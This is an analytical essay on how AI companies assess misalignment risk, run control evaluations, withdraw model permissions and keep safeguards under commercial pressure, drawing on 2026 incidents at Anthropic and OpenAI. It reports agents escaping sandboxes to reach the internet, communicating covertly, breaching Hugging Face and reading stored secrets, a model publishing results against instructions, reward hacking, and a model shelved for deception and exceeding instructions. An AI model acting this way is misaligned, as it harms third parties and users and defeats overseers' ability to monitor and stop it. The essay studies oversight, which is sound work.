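Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public attempt to combine experience with tests and safeguards. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run to see what problems would come up. An internal team and METR reviewed it, and both accepted its estimate of the risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Anthropic's safety policy now calls for a report every three to six months on all the company's models, including those it uses only internally.

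The April update starts from the idea that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful act and succeeds. Anthropic therefore estimates separately how likely an attempt is and how likely its monitoring and security are to stop one. This is close to treating *a* and *d* separately in the formula for expected harm, although Anthropic states its conclusions in words instead of multiplying numbers.

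In February, the company made three claims about whether Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals that it would pursue consistently:

- Its training was unlikely to produce them, judging by earlier models and by what the training rewarded.
- Staged scenarios, examination of the model's internals, monitoring of early use and outside tests found no sign of them.
- The model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from such an assessment.

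Anthropic considered none of these claims sufficient alone. It was less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular situations, because its tests might not include the right ones. It relied on safeguards to cover that remaining risk. It also argued that Opus 4.6 would struggle to carry out an ambitious harmful plan under monitoring, because the model was bad at long, complex plans and at reasoning without leaving a readable trace.

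Using several kinds of evidence is better than relying on a clean record, because some of the evidence would hold up if the rest were wrong. For example, Anthropic deliberately trained misaligned models and found that they usually behaved inconsistently or admitted what they were doing. Making one keep a secret took a great deal of extra training. This suggests that a small training mistake is unlikely to produce a model that hides its aims. However, those models were weaker than Opus 4.6 and much weaker than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said in April that this significantly limited how far the result applied.

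Most of these arguments also depend on the assumption that a model can't hide what it is doing. Anthropic accepted in its August report that many of its claims would fail if models had a strong ability to do so, and Mowshowitz agrees. Anthropic also uses tests of that ability to estimate both how likely an attempt is and how well its safeguards would work. If the tests understate that ability, the company will underestimate the likelihood of an attempt and overestimate its safeguards.

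The tests also have gaps. In a business simulation not designed to test alignment, Opus 4.6 showed mildly concerning behavior that Anthropic said it would not have expected based on its main assessment. OpenAI has also found behavior in use that its tests had missed.

### Sixteen staff in place of a saturated test

A company can also argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Anthropic made this argument about automated research. It tested models on research and engineering tasks, and low scores were good evidence that the models couldn't replace its staff. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of these tests, meaning it scored too high for them to measure how capable it was. High scores didn't prove that the model could do a researcher's whole job, but Anthropic had lost its best evidence that it couldn't.

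For Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none of them thought so.

In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized this part of the February report. According to the review, the most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 could have chosen it while believing there was a 49% chance. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

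Five employees had at first given less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted them and said that they either had a different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that employees might find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than in a survey. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

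METR also criticized Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically before reaching that point. For example, it might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people only chose the direction.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic told METR that the employee it had wrongly counted as a no "was clearly answering something different", and gave more details about how staff used the model and about the model's mistakes. METR found these details useful but still insufficient. It also wrote a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the count, but it advised readers to use the original.

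METR agreed with the rating mainly because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. A company doesn't have a clean record from public use when it first uses a model internally, and it never gets one if it doesn't release the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding and for generating data.

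The company reviewed Model 2 before using it widely, and first tried it in places with better controls. But Mowshowitz notes that the review was much shorter than a full assessment, consisted mostly of discussions among senior people, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. So the company has the least evidence about a model when it first decides how much access to give it.

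Anthropic has since stopped running the saturated tests. It built a harder one called CoBench, in which a model gets the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model capable of replacing its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

CoBench is still informative, but it may not stay that way for long if scores keep rising like this. It is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 even though Anthropic considered Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

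By September Anthropic was also looking for the acceleration that METR had warned about. It had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, but acknowledged that its measurements lagged behind events. Its August report had already noted early signs of possible acceleration. A company that waits to confirm a doubling before tightening its safeguards could therefore act too late.

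### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating for misalignment stayed at "very low" through four assessments before it changed in August 2026.

| Date | Main models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
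| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The change followed the three incidents in Anthropic's tests and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. In the fourth, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a security test. Anthropic says it changed the rating because it was less sure that it understood its models, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

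This is a reasonable response to a surprise. The incidents caused nothing close to a catastrophe and happened in unusual conditions. But they were also evidence that the company's earlier assessments could miss things. In April, in a passage Redwood Research quotes, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk." That was a different model, but the company had used similar methods to assess both.

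It is difficult to base permissions on these ratings because they have no numerical definitions. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the same risk "medium". In June Anthropic had to correct a summary that described the risk as "low" when the full text described it as "very low". If each permission tier required a particular rating, a company would need to define that rating before it knew which model it wanted to promote.

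A rating can also be wrong because a safeguard was not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for contractors' chats for eleven months. The August report that disclosed this also downgraded a safety verdict from February.

### What a control evaluation adds

If an agent has never attempted harm, its record provides no evidence about *d*, the share of attempts that the safeguards would stop. Similarly, a year without a fire doesn't show whether a building's sprinklers work. A control evaluation provides evidence about *d* because the testers make the attempts themselves.

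The rule of three applies here too. If safeguards stop all of 300 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss is about 1%, which supports a *d* of 0.99. They would have to stop all of 6,000 attempts to support a *d* of 0.9995, which an agent might need before it could change shared code. A company can stage 6,000 attempts far sooner than it could wait for them to happen, and can repeat the test for each new model. A control evaluation also avoids part of the problem of observation, because it doesn't matter if the model recognizes the test as long as it tries as hard as it can to defeat the safeguards.

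The result still depends on how good the testers are. If their 300 attempts are variations on 20 ideas, and the safeguards stop either every version of an idea or none, the upper bound is about 14%. To lower it, the testers need new ideas, not more variations. A model that is better than they are at finding weaknesses may think of ideas that they don't.

Testers can ask the model itself to play the attacker, which helps if it is more inventive than they are. Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention when Anthropic instructed it to. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at this, and treats the result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. But if the model holds back, or the testers give it poor instructions, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.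 The testers can check for this by having people or other models attack the same safeguards, and by comparing the model's attempts with its work on equally difficult tasks that it has no reason to fail deliberately.

A test also has to cover the whole arrangement the company will use. Three days after publishing its April update, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. Even a perfect result for one component would not show whether the rest of the system would pass on its warning or whether anyone would act on it.

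A clean record and a good control evaluation together can justify moving an agent to a tier where the company could undo whatever the safeguards missed. The highest permission tier also requires evidence about the agent's aims, and in August Anthropic became less certain of the evidence it had.

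## Whether permissions can be withdrawn in practice

Giving an agent more permissions on incomplete evidence is a reasonable risk if the company can reverse the decision. Reversing it can mean stopping a running job, removing the model's access, or undoing work that builds on the model's output. OpenAI had to attempt all three in 2026, and it published enough about its decisions to show where the difficulties are.

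### Stopping a job, removing access and undoing work

Permission to keep running a job is the easiest permission to withdraw, because one engineer can decide to end the process, and the model then produces no more output. If the company has saved the job's progress, it can resume the job later from the same point. It is harder to notice in time that the job should stop.

Removing a model's access takes longer than ending a job. Over months, staff connect the model to code repositories, datasets, messaging tools and other agents, and each connection may have its own password or key. These connections remain after a job ends, so the next job can use them. The company also has to find another way to do the model's work and decide what would justify restoring access.

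Undoing the model's work is harder still, because other people and systems have already used it. The company can delete code that the model wrote, but newer code may depend on it. A mistaken result may have persuaded a team to drop a promising project. If the model's output went into a successor's training data, the company usually has to retrain the successor from an earlier point. It can do this if it has kept that earlier version, but it loses all the training it has done since. According to thezvi, Anthropic had to rewind the training of Mythos after a bad alignment mistake.

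The amount to undo also grows with time. Suppose that a model makes 10 flawed changes to shared code, and that every two flawed or dependent pieces of code lead to one more each week. After *t* weeks, the number of affected pieces is

**10 × 1.5ᵗ**

which is about 51 after four weeks and 256 after eight. These numbers are invented, and real growth would slow down eventually. But the company could stop the model as quickly in the eighth week as on the first day, and it would have about 25 times as much to repair.

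### A model that lost its access and got it back

OpenAI's most successful withdrawal of permissions involved the long-running model whose persistence had exposed gaps in the company's monitoring. OpenAI had a good reason to keep using the model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The company at first allowed only limited, monitored internal use, and staff soon found unwanted behavior that earlier tests had missed.

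OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that can pause a session until the user reviews it. Then it restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had observed no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

This is how a permission ladder should work, although a few weeks without a serious incident can't rule out rare failures. OpenAI's limits on the model's use helped, because a pause interrupted relatively little work. OpenAI says it made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less. Each adjustment gives the model slightly more freedom, so it deserves some of the same scrutiny as the decision to restore access.

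Even in this case, OpenAI could not undo everything. The model had found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest, in which participants try to reach a set level of performance in as few training steps as possible. Staff had told it to share its results only on the company's Slack, but it submitted them to the contest's public website. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several participants had already used the method. OpenAI lists six later records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, that all cite the submission. One came from the company Prime Intellect, which was testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the contest. Opus had found the submission and built on it.

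The method was useful, so its spread did no obvious harm. A subtly flawed method could have spread the same way, and OpenAI could not have made other people stop using it.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their cybersecurity skills, and the restrictions meant to isolate them from the internet failed. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

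OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. Staff opened a security investigation the next day, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service by July 8 and resumed the tests.

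The agents regained internet access on the day staff finished rebuilding, and attacked Hugging Face over the following days. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, after another alert, and linked them to the attack a day later. By then, more than seven weeks had passed since OpenAI staff first noticed something wrong, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

Staff could presumably have ended the tests at any point, so the failure was mostly one of information and judgment. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know that the agents had improvised a way to communicate, or how much this mattered, so they repaired the service and let the agents continue without dealing with the behavior that had caused the trouble.

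The decision might have been easier if monitoring of the models' reasoning had covered these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it easily removed the responsible model by deactivating it, encrypting it and restricting researchers' access to it. Cleaning up was much harder. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. After such an incident, a company has to replace every secret that an agent might have copied. Axios reports that another internal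 model used access that earlier agents had left behind.

Some of the damage could not be undone. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, including some in which agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. Once an image is on the internet, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

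The research model's training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks in unintended ways, which can make the behavior more common. Taking away a model's access does not remove such a tendency, which could reappear in later models if the company trains them the same way.

### Two pauses in training

After the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models' work in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Kahn dates this pause to late July, and OpenAI announced it on August 18.

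Fortune (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety concerns. The company's policy had already committed it to pausing if a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI thought Astra might have reached that level. A commitment like this helps because managers make it before they know which project they would have to interrupt.

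When OpenAI announced the pause, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and many Astra jobs had not resumed. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. This order is sensible because it needs that work to judge whether the rest can safely continue.

The new controls failed about a month later. On September 20 an agent in training reached the public internet when it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for the most serious alerts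 applied here, staff took about five times as long as allowed.

OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and decided not to resume training the model responsible. Its conditions for restarting were clearer than in early July. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then have testers attack the system again.

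IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but detection limits the damage only if somebody can then stop the job. A safety case therefore also needs evidence that the job can be stopped.

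OpenAI deserves some credit for pausing, and it reacted much faster in September than in July. But each time, it withdrew access only after a safeguard had failed, and thezvi argues that such a pause doesn't mean the system worked.

### What a 35-second stop changes

OpenAI has since built the system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, and it also halts output if the system itself fails.

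The 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay that matters:

**time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt**

In September, detection took about 12 minutes and everything after it took about 150. If staff had used a 35-second stop as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of 162. An automatic stop like the one OpenAI now uses would have cut the time online to about 13 minutes, nearly all of which would have been spent on detection.

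A faster switch would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. Staff received an alert on June 27 but did not begin stopping the tests until 22 days later, because they had not thought it necessary. Automatic pauses can take that decision away from staff when the sign of trouble is clear, such as a model reaching the internet. They are less suitable for ambiguous signs, because frequent false alarms would interrupt useful work and might tempt staff to turn the system off.

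OpenAI's pauses also mostly involved models it could do without. One was in limited use, another was a research prototype, and a third was still in training. The September pause was a harder test because it covered all the company's most capable models for eleven days, but staff could presumably still use older ones. None of these cases shows what would happen if a company had to remove a model that most of its staff relied on every day.

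### Why waiting makes withdrawal more expensive

Staff come to depend on a model's work. Researchers Anthropic polled said they produce about four times as much with Claude. If they are right, losing AI completely would cut their output to about a quarter.

Usually a company would lose much less, because it could go back to an earlier model. Some of Astra's work probably moved to OpenAI's other models in August, when those models received more computing power. But a fallback model must also be free of the fault that led to the withdrawal. Both the research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face incident.

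Withdrawing permissions is particularly awkward when a company depends on models for security, as OpenAI expects to. OpenAI already has teams of its models test the barriers around its research. If it began to distrust a whole family of models, removing them could disable part of its defenses when it needed them most. It could keep models from another source as a fallback for this work. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done.

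Staff skills may fade as well. A researcher who hasn't investigated a failed training run by hand for two years will probably be slow at it, and a new recruit may never have learned. This is hard to notice while the model is available, because the work still gets done. Airlines have pilots practice flying by hand for a similar reason. Staff at an AI company also need many of these skills to check the model's work and recognize when it should stop.

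Unfinished work also makes permissions harder to withdraw. An agent that has spent weeks on a project may leave behind half-written code, running experiments and other agents waiting for instructions. An employer can ask a departing employee for handover notes, but a company can't rely on notes from a model it has just stopped trusting. It would do better to have the agent document its work throughout, and to check from time to time that a person or another model can take over.

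These costs make managers slower to act. Suppose that stopping a model costs *C*, that letting a real fault continue would cost *H*, and that stopping prevents all of that harm. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, stopping is worthwhile when

**p > C / H**

In another invented example, *C* is $100,000 and *H* is $10 million, so the company should stop once it thinks the chance of a real fault is above 1%. If dependence on the model raises *C* to $2 million, the company should wait until the chance is above 20%, which means it needs far stronger evidence to act on the same danger. A company that pauses can also lose ground to competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause, saying that its own safeguards prevented the behavior that might require one.

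### Measuring revocability

A company could test whether it can withdraw a permission before it grants one. The measures below are suggestions, not an industry standard.

| Measure | A way to test it | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Stage a harmful action without warning staff, and time how long the job keeps running. | The automatic stop fails, or nobody on call feels entitled to end the job. |
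| Time to remove access | Withdraw all of a model's permissions, then try every old password, key and connection. | Any of them still works. |
| Continuity | Have a team work for a week without the model. | Security or monitoring work stops. |
| Traceability | Pick one of the model's old contributions and find everything that depends on it. | Staff can't tell which model produced it or who used it. |

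When a company measures how long it takes to stop an AI system, the slowest result matters more than the average. A company whose automatic stop works in nine drills out of ten might report a typical time of under a minute despite a two-hour delay in the tenth. Drills should therefore cover nights, weekends and failures of the automatic stop.

Continuity is the share of a team's normal output that it can maintain without the model:

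**continuity = output without the model / output with it**

A company should calculate this separately for different kinds of work. If 90% of work can continue but the other 10% includes monitoring other models, the company isn't ready to withdraw the model. Repeating the drill also gives some warning of fading skills. If a team managed 80% of its normal output in January and 50% in July, it has become more dependent on the model. The company can't tell from the drill alone whether the staff have lost skills or the model has become more useful.

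A company that labeled 95% of a model's 20,000 changes would still not know the origin of the other 1,000. Labels would also have to cover datasets and experimental results, since a flaw can spread through those even if no one copies any code.

A company may be able to trace a model's contribution but not remove it. In the training contest, participants credited the OpenAI model's submission, so anyone could see where the method had gone, but OpenAI couldn't take it back. An irreversible action like this needs a person's approval beforehand, even if the company can stop the model quickly.

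## Whether safeguards survive commercial pressure

Monitoring, drills and approval steps take time and money even in a year when nothing goes wrong. A competitor that skips them can move faster. In a simple game theory model, two companies could each end up loosening safeguards that both would prefer to keep.

### A game with two companies

Suppose that companies A and B are equally strong, and that each must either keep strict safeguards on its internal use of AI or loosen them. The table gives each company's yearly profit in billions of dollars, with A's first. (The numbers are invented.)

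| | B keeps safeguards | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **A loosens** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

A company that loosens its safeguards alone finishes its research sooner and takes customers from the other, so it earns 8 while the careful company earns 3. If both loosen, neither gets ahead, and accidents leave each with 4. Whatever B does, A earns more by loosening, since 8 is more than 6 and 4 is more than 3, and the same is true for B. So both loosen and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had kept their safeguards. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, so the real outcome is worse than it shows.

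A shared rule changes the result if breaking it costs enough. Suppose that the law requires the safeguards, and that a company that loosens them can expect to lose 3 in fines:

| | B keeps safeguards | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **A loosens** | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |

Now each company does better by keeping its safeguards, whatever the other does. The expected fine has to be more than 2, the most a company can gain by loosening them. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the fine itself has to be more than 4.

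Liability can work the same way. Suppose loosening adds 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm to other people. A company that had to pay for all of it would expect to lose an extra $3 billion a year. But a company worth $50 billion can't pay more than $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $1.5 billion. Loosening alone would then earn it 6.5, which is still more than 6.

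A damaging incident changes what managers believe, since they may have assumed that an accident would do the company little harm. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident even though Anthropic was insisting it had no need to slow down and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios reported. This does not follow from the game as first set out, but it makes sense if the incident changed what OpenAI thought it could lose. The effect may fade as people forget the incident.

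Companies also compete for many years, which gives them another reason to keep their safeguards. Suppose each company keeps its safeguards until the other loosens, and then loosens for good. A company that loosens first earns 8 in the first year but only 4 a year afterwards, so by the end of the third year it has earned less in total than if it had kept its safeguards. This restraint requires each company to see what the other is doing, which is hard when the safeguards apply to internal work.

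### Policies that depend on competitors

Several companies' safety policies depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Such a clause could discourage competitors from loosening their safeguards, because they would expect any lead to be short-lived. But a company that wrongly believes a competitor has loosened its safeguards could also use the clause to justify loosening its own.

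Google DeepMind had included a similar condition in its Frontier Safety Framework two months earlier. It tightened that framework in September 2025, when it extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic's retreat was the most openly announced. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had listed the safeguards the company would need at each level of capability and committed it to pausing development if it couldn't meet them. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* compares this policy with its February 2026 replacement, which no longer includes the commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company now prefers more flexible responses. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC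 Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A company that pauses alone is in the position of the careful company that earns 3 in the first table.

Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) included sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. These have some value, since METR could not have criticized Anthropic's survey of 16 employees if the company had not disclosed it.

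*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word. The LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes an admission that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic there recalls hearing from its employees more than a dozen times that it had. A promise that a company can drop once it becomes expensive does not change the payoffs in the table. But Anthropic dropped this promise publicly and gave its reasons, so customers, employees and lawmakers could respond.

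OpenAI has since made one of its policies harder to change quietly. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, the company commits to presenting material changes to a board committee and publishing them, with its reasons, within 30 days. However, the framework covers internal use in only some cases, and under the older *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can reject the internal safety group's recommendations.

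Since the summer, OpenAI has tightened its practices faster than its written policies, and a company can relax a practice more easily before writing it down. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. By August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. But when OpenAI published its early guidelines for safety cases in late September, it was still working on a framework to codify them.

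### How safeguards erode

Safeguards can also weaken while the written policy stays the same. A company might raise the level of suspicion that triggers an alarm, exempt urgent projects from monitoring, or give reviewers less time.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a change of this kind at NASA. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces how the agency came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hot gas escaped past the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

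Engineers had found damage to one of these rings as early as the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design was not supposed to allow any. They studied it, concluded that the safety margin was still adequate, and approved more flights. Each safe return made damage seem more normal, so a slightly worse case needed less explanation. In 1985 NASA formally made the problem a reason not to launch, then waived the restriction for every later flight through Challenger's last. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

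Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular account that managers knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. She found that years of pressure over schedules and budgets had changed what people accepted as normal. She also found that information was so scattered across the organization that few people could see the whole pattern, a problem she called structural secrecy.

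NASA redesigned the joint after the accident, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after growing used to pieces of insulating foam striking the craft during launch. The first accident had made people careful about the rings but hadn't stopped them from accepting a different fault.

An AI company could drift in the same way. Suppose that its safeguards catch 99% of harmful attempts. It raises the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, and detection falls to 97%. It exempts 5% of its work from monitoring to meet deadlines. Reviewers with less time then wrongly dismiss 4% of real alerts. If harmful attempts are spread evenly across the work, the share that the safeguards catch is now

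**d = 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 0.885**

The share that gets through has risen from 1% to about 11.5%, although each change probably looked minor to whoever approved it. A misaligned agent that could tell which work was exempt would get an even larger share through.

Some loosening of safeguards is sensible. People may take alarms more seriously when fewer of them are false. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company planned to make Astra's safeguards less intrusive after launch, as it had with its long-running model. To tell sensible loosening from erosion, a company could repeat the same control evaluation after every change and compare the result with the original safeguards, not just the previous version. NASA's engineers, by contrast, came to judge new damage against earlier flights instead of the original design.

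Scattered information is a better explanation than habit for OpenAI's decision to continue its tests before the attack on Hugging Face. The decision looks a little like the early shuttle flights, but the warnings built up over weeks rather than years.

### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

The best evidence that safeguards can withstand commercial pressure is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them.

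OpenAI gave up a valuable product when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which is what customers want from an agent. The decision also shows that OpenAI's tests could stop a release. The company released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most aligned model yet at the start of September, but not its successor.

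However, the decision may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to cancel the release as well. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous to use in research. Canceling a release doesn't stop staff from using a model internally, although Jain said the company wanted internal development to be safe too.

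OpenAI had also accepted delays before it was sure they were necessary. In early August it slowed the release of the original Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In November it acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

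Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI's overhead is estimated at 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use, or about a sixth of the combined total. Its share of a whole computing cluster would be smaller, because the estimate leaves out the computing power that updates a model during training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) therefore overstates the overhead when it describes it as a fifth of a cluster and "a severe efficiency tax". Even so, a company that wanted to cut costs would notice the expense.

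### Two disputes inside OpenAI

Evidence of erosion at OpenAI is harder to interpret, because the company disputes much of it. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a sale of shares to the public. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI does not dispute the report that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says its research leaders in these areas all report to Jain.

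Specialists who work closer to the people building models may notice problems sooner, and nobody appears to have lost a job. But each could decide that the risk in their own area is acceptable without anyone adding the risks together, much as NASA's offices each held part of the evidence. A lot depends on how well Jain's staff combine the assessments. The company stopped GPT-6.1 two months after the reported change, so the new arrangement had not removed its ability to stop a model.

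Three days after that decision became public, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

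According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details.

The three researchers give a different account. Korbak says the company told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which he describes as his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says she was given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it, but they hadn't. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press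 concerns about monitoring Astra, and worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to enforce confidentiality rules, particularly after a security breach, and people who break those rules may also be raising legitimate concerns. But the effect on safeguards depends less on why OpenAI dismissed these employees than on what their former colleagues conclude from the dismissals. Someone who has to report an alert or object to a launch needs to believe that doing so won't end their career. Without a detailed explanation of the dismissals, cautious employees may avoid conduct the company wouldn't object to.

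Balesni had also been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI models. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI could point to the model's better behavior and to the monitoring it had added. That may be a reasonable tradeoff, but it relies more on judgments about the model's aims, and control measures were supposed to make those judgments less important.

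### Written rules and visible costs

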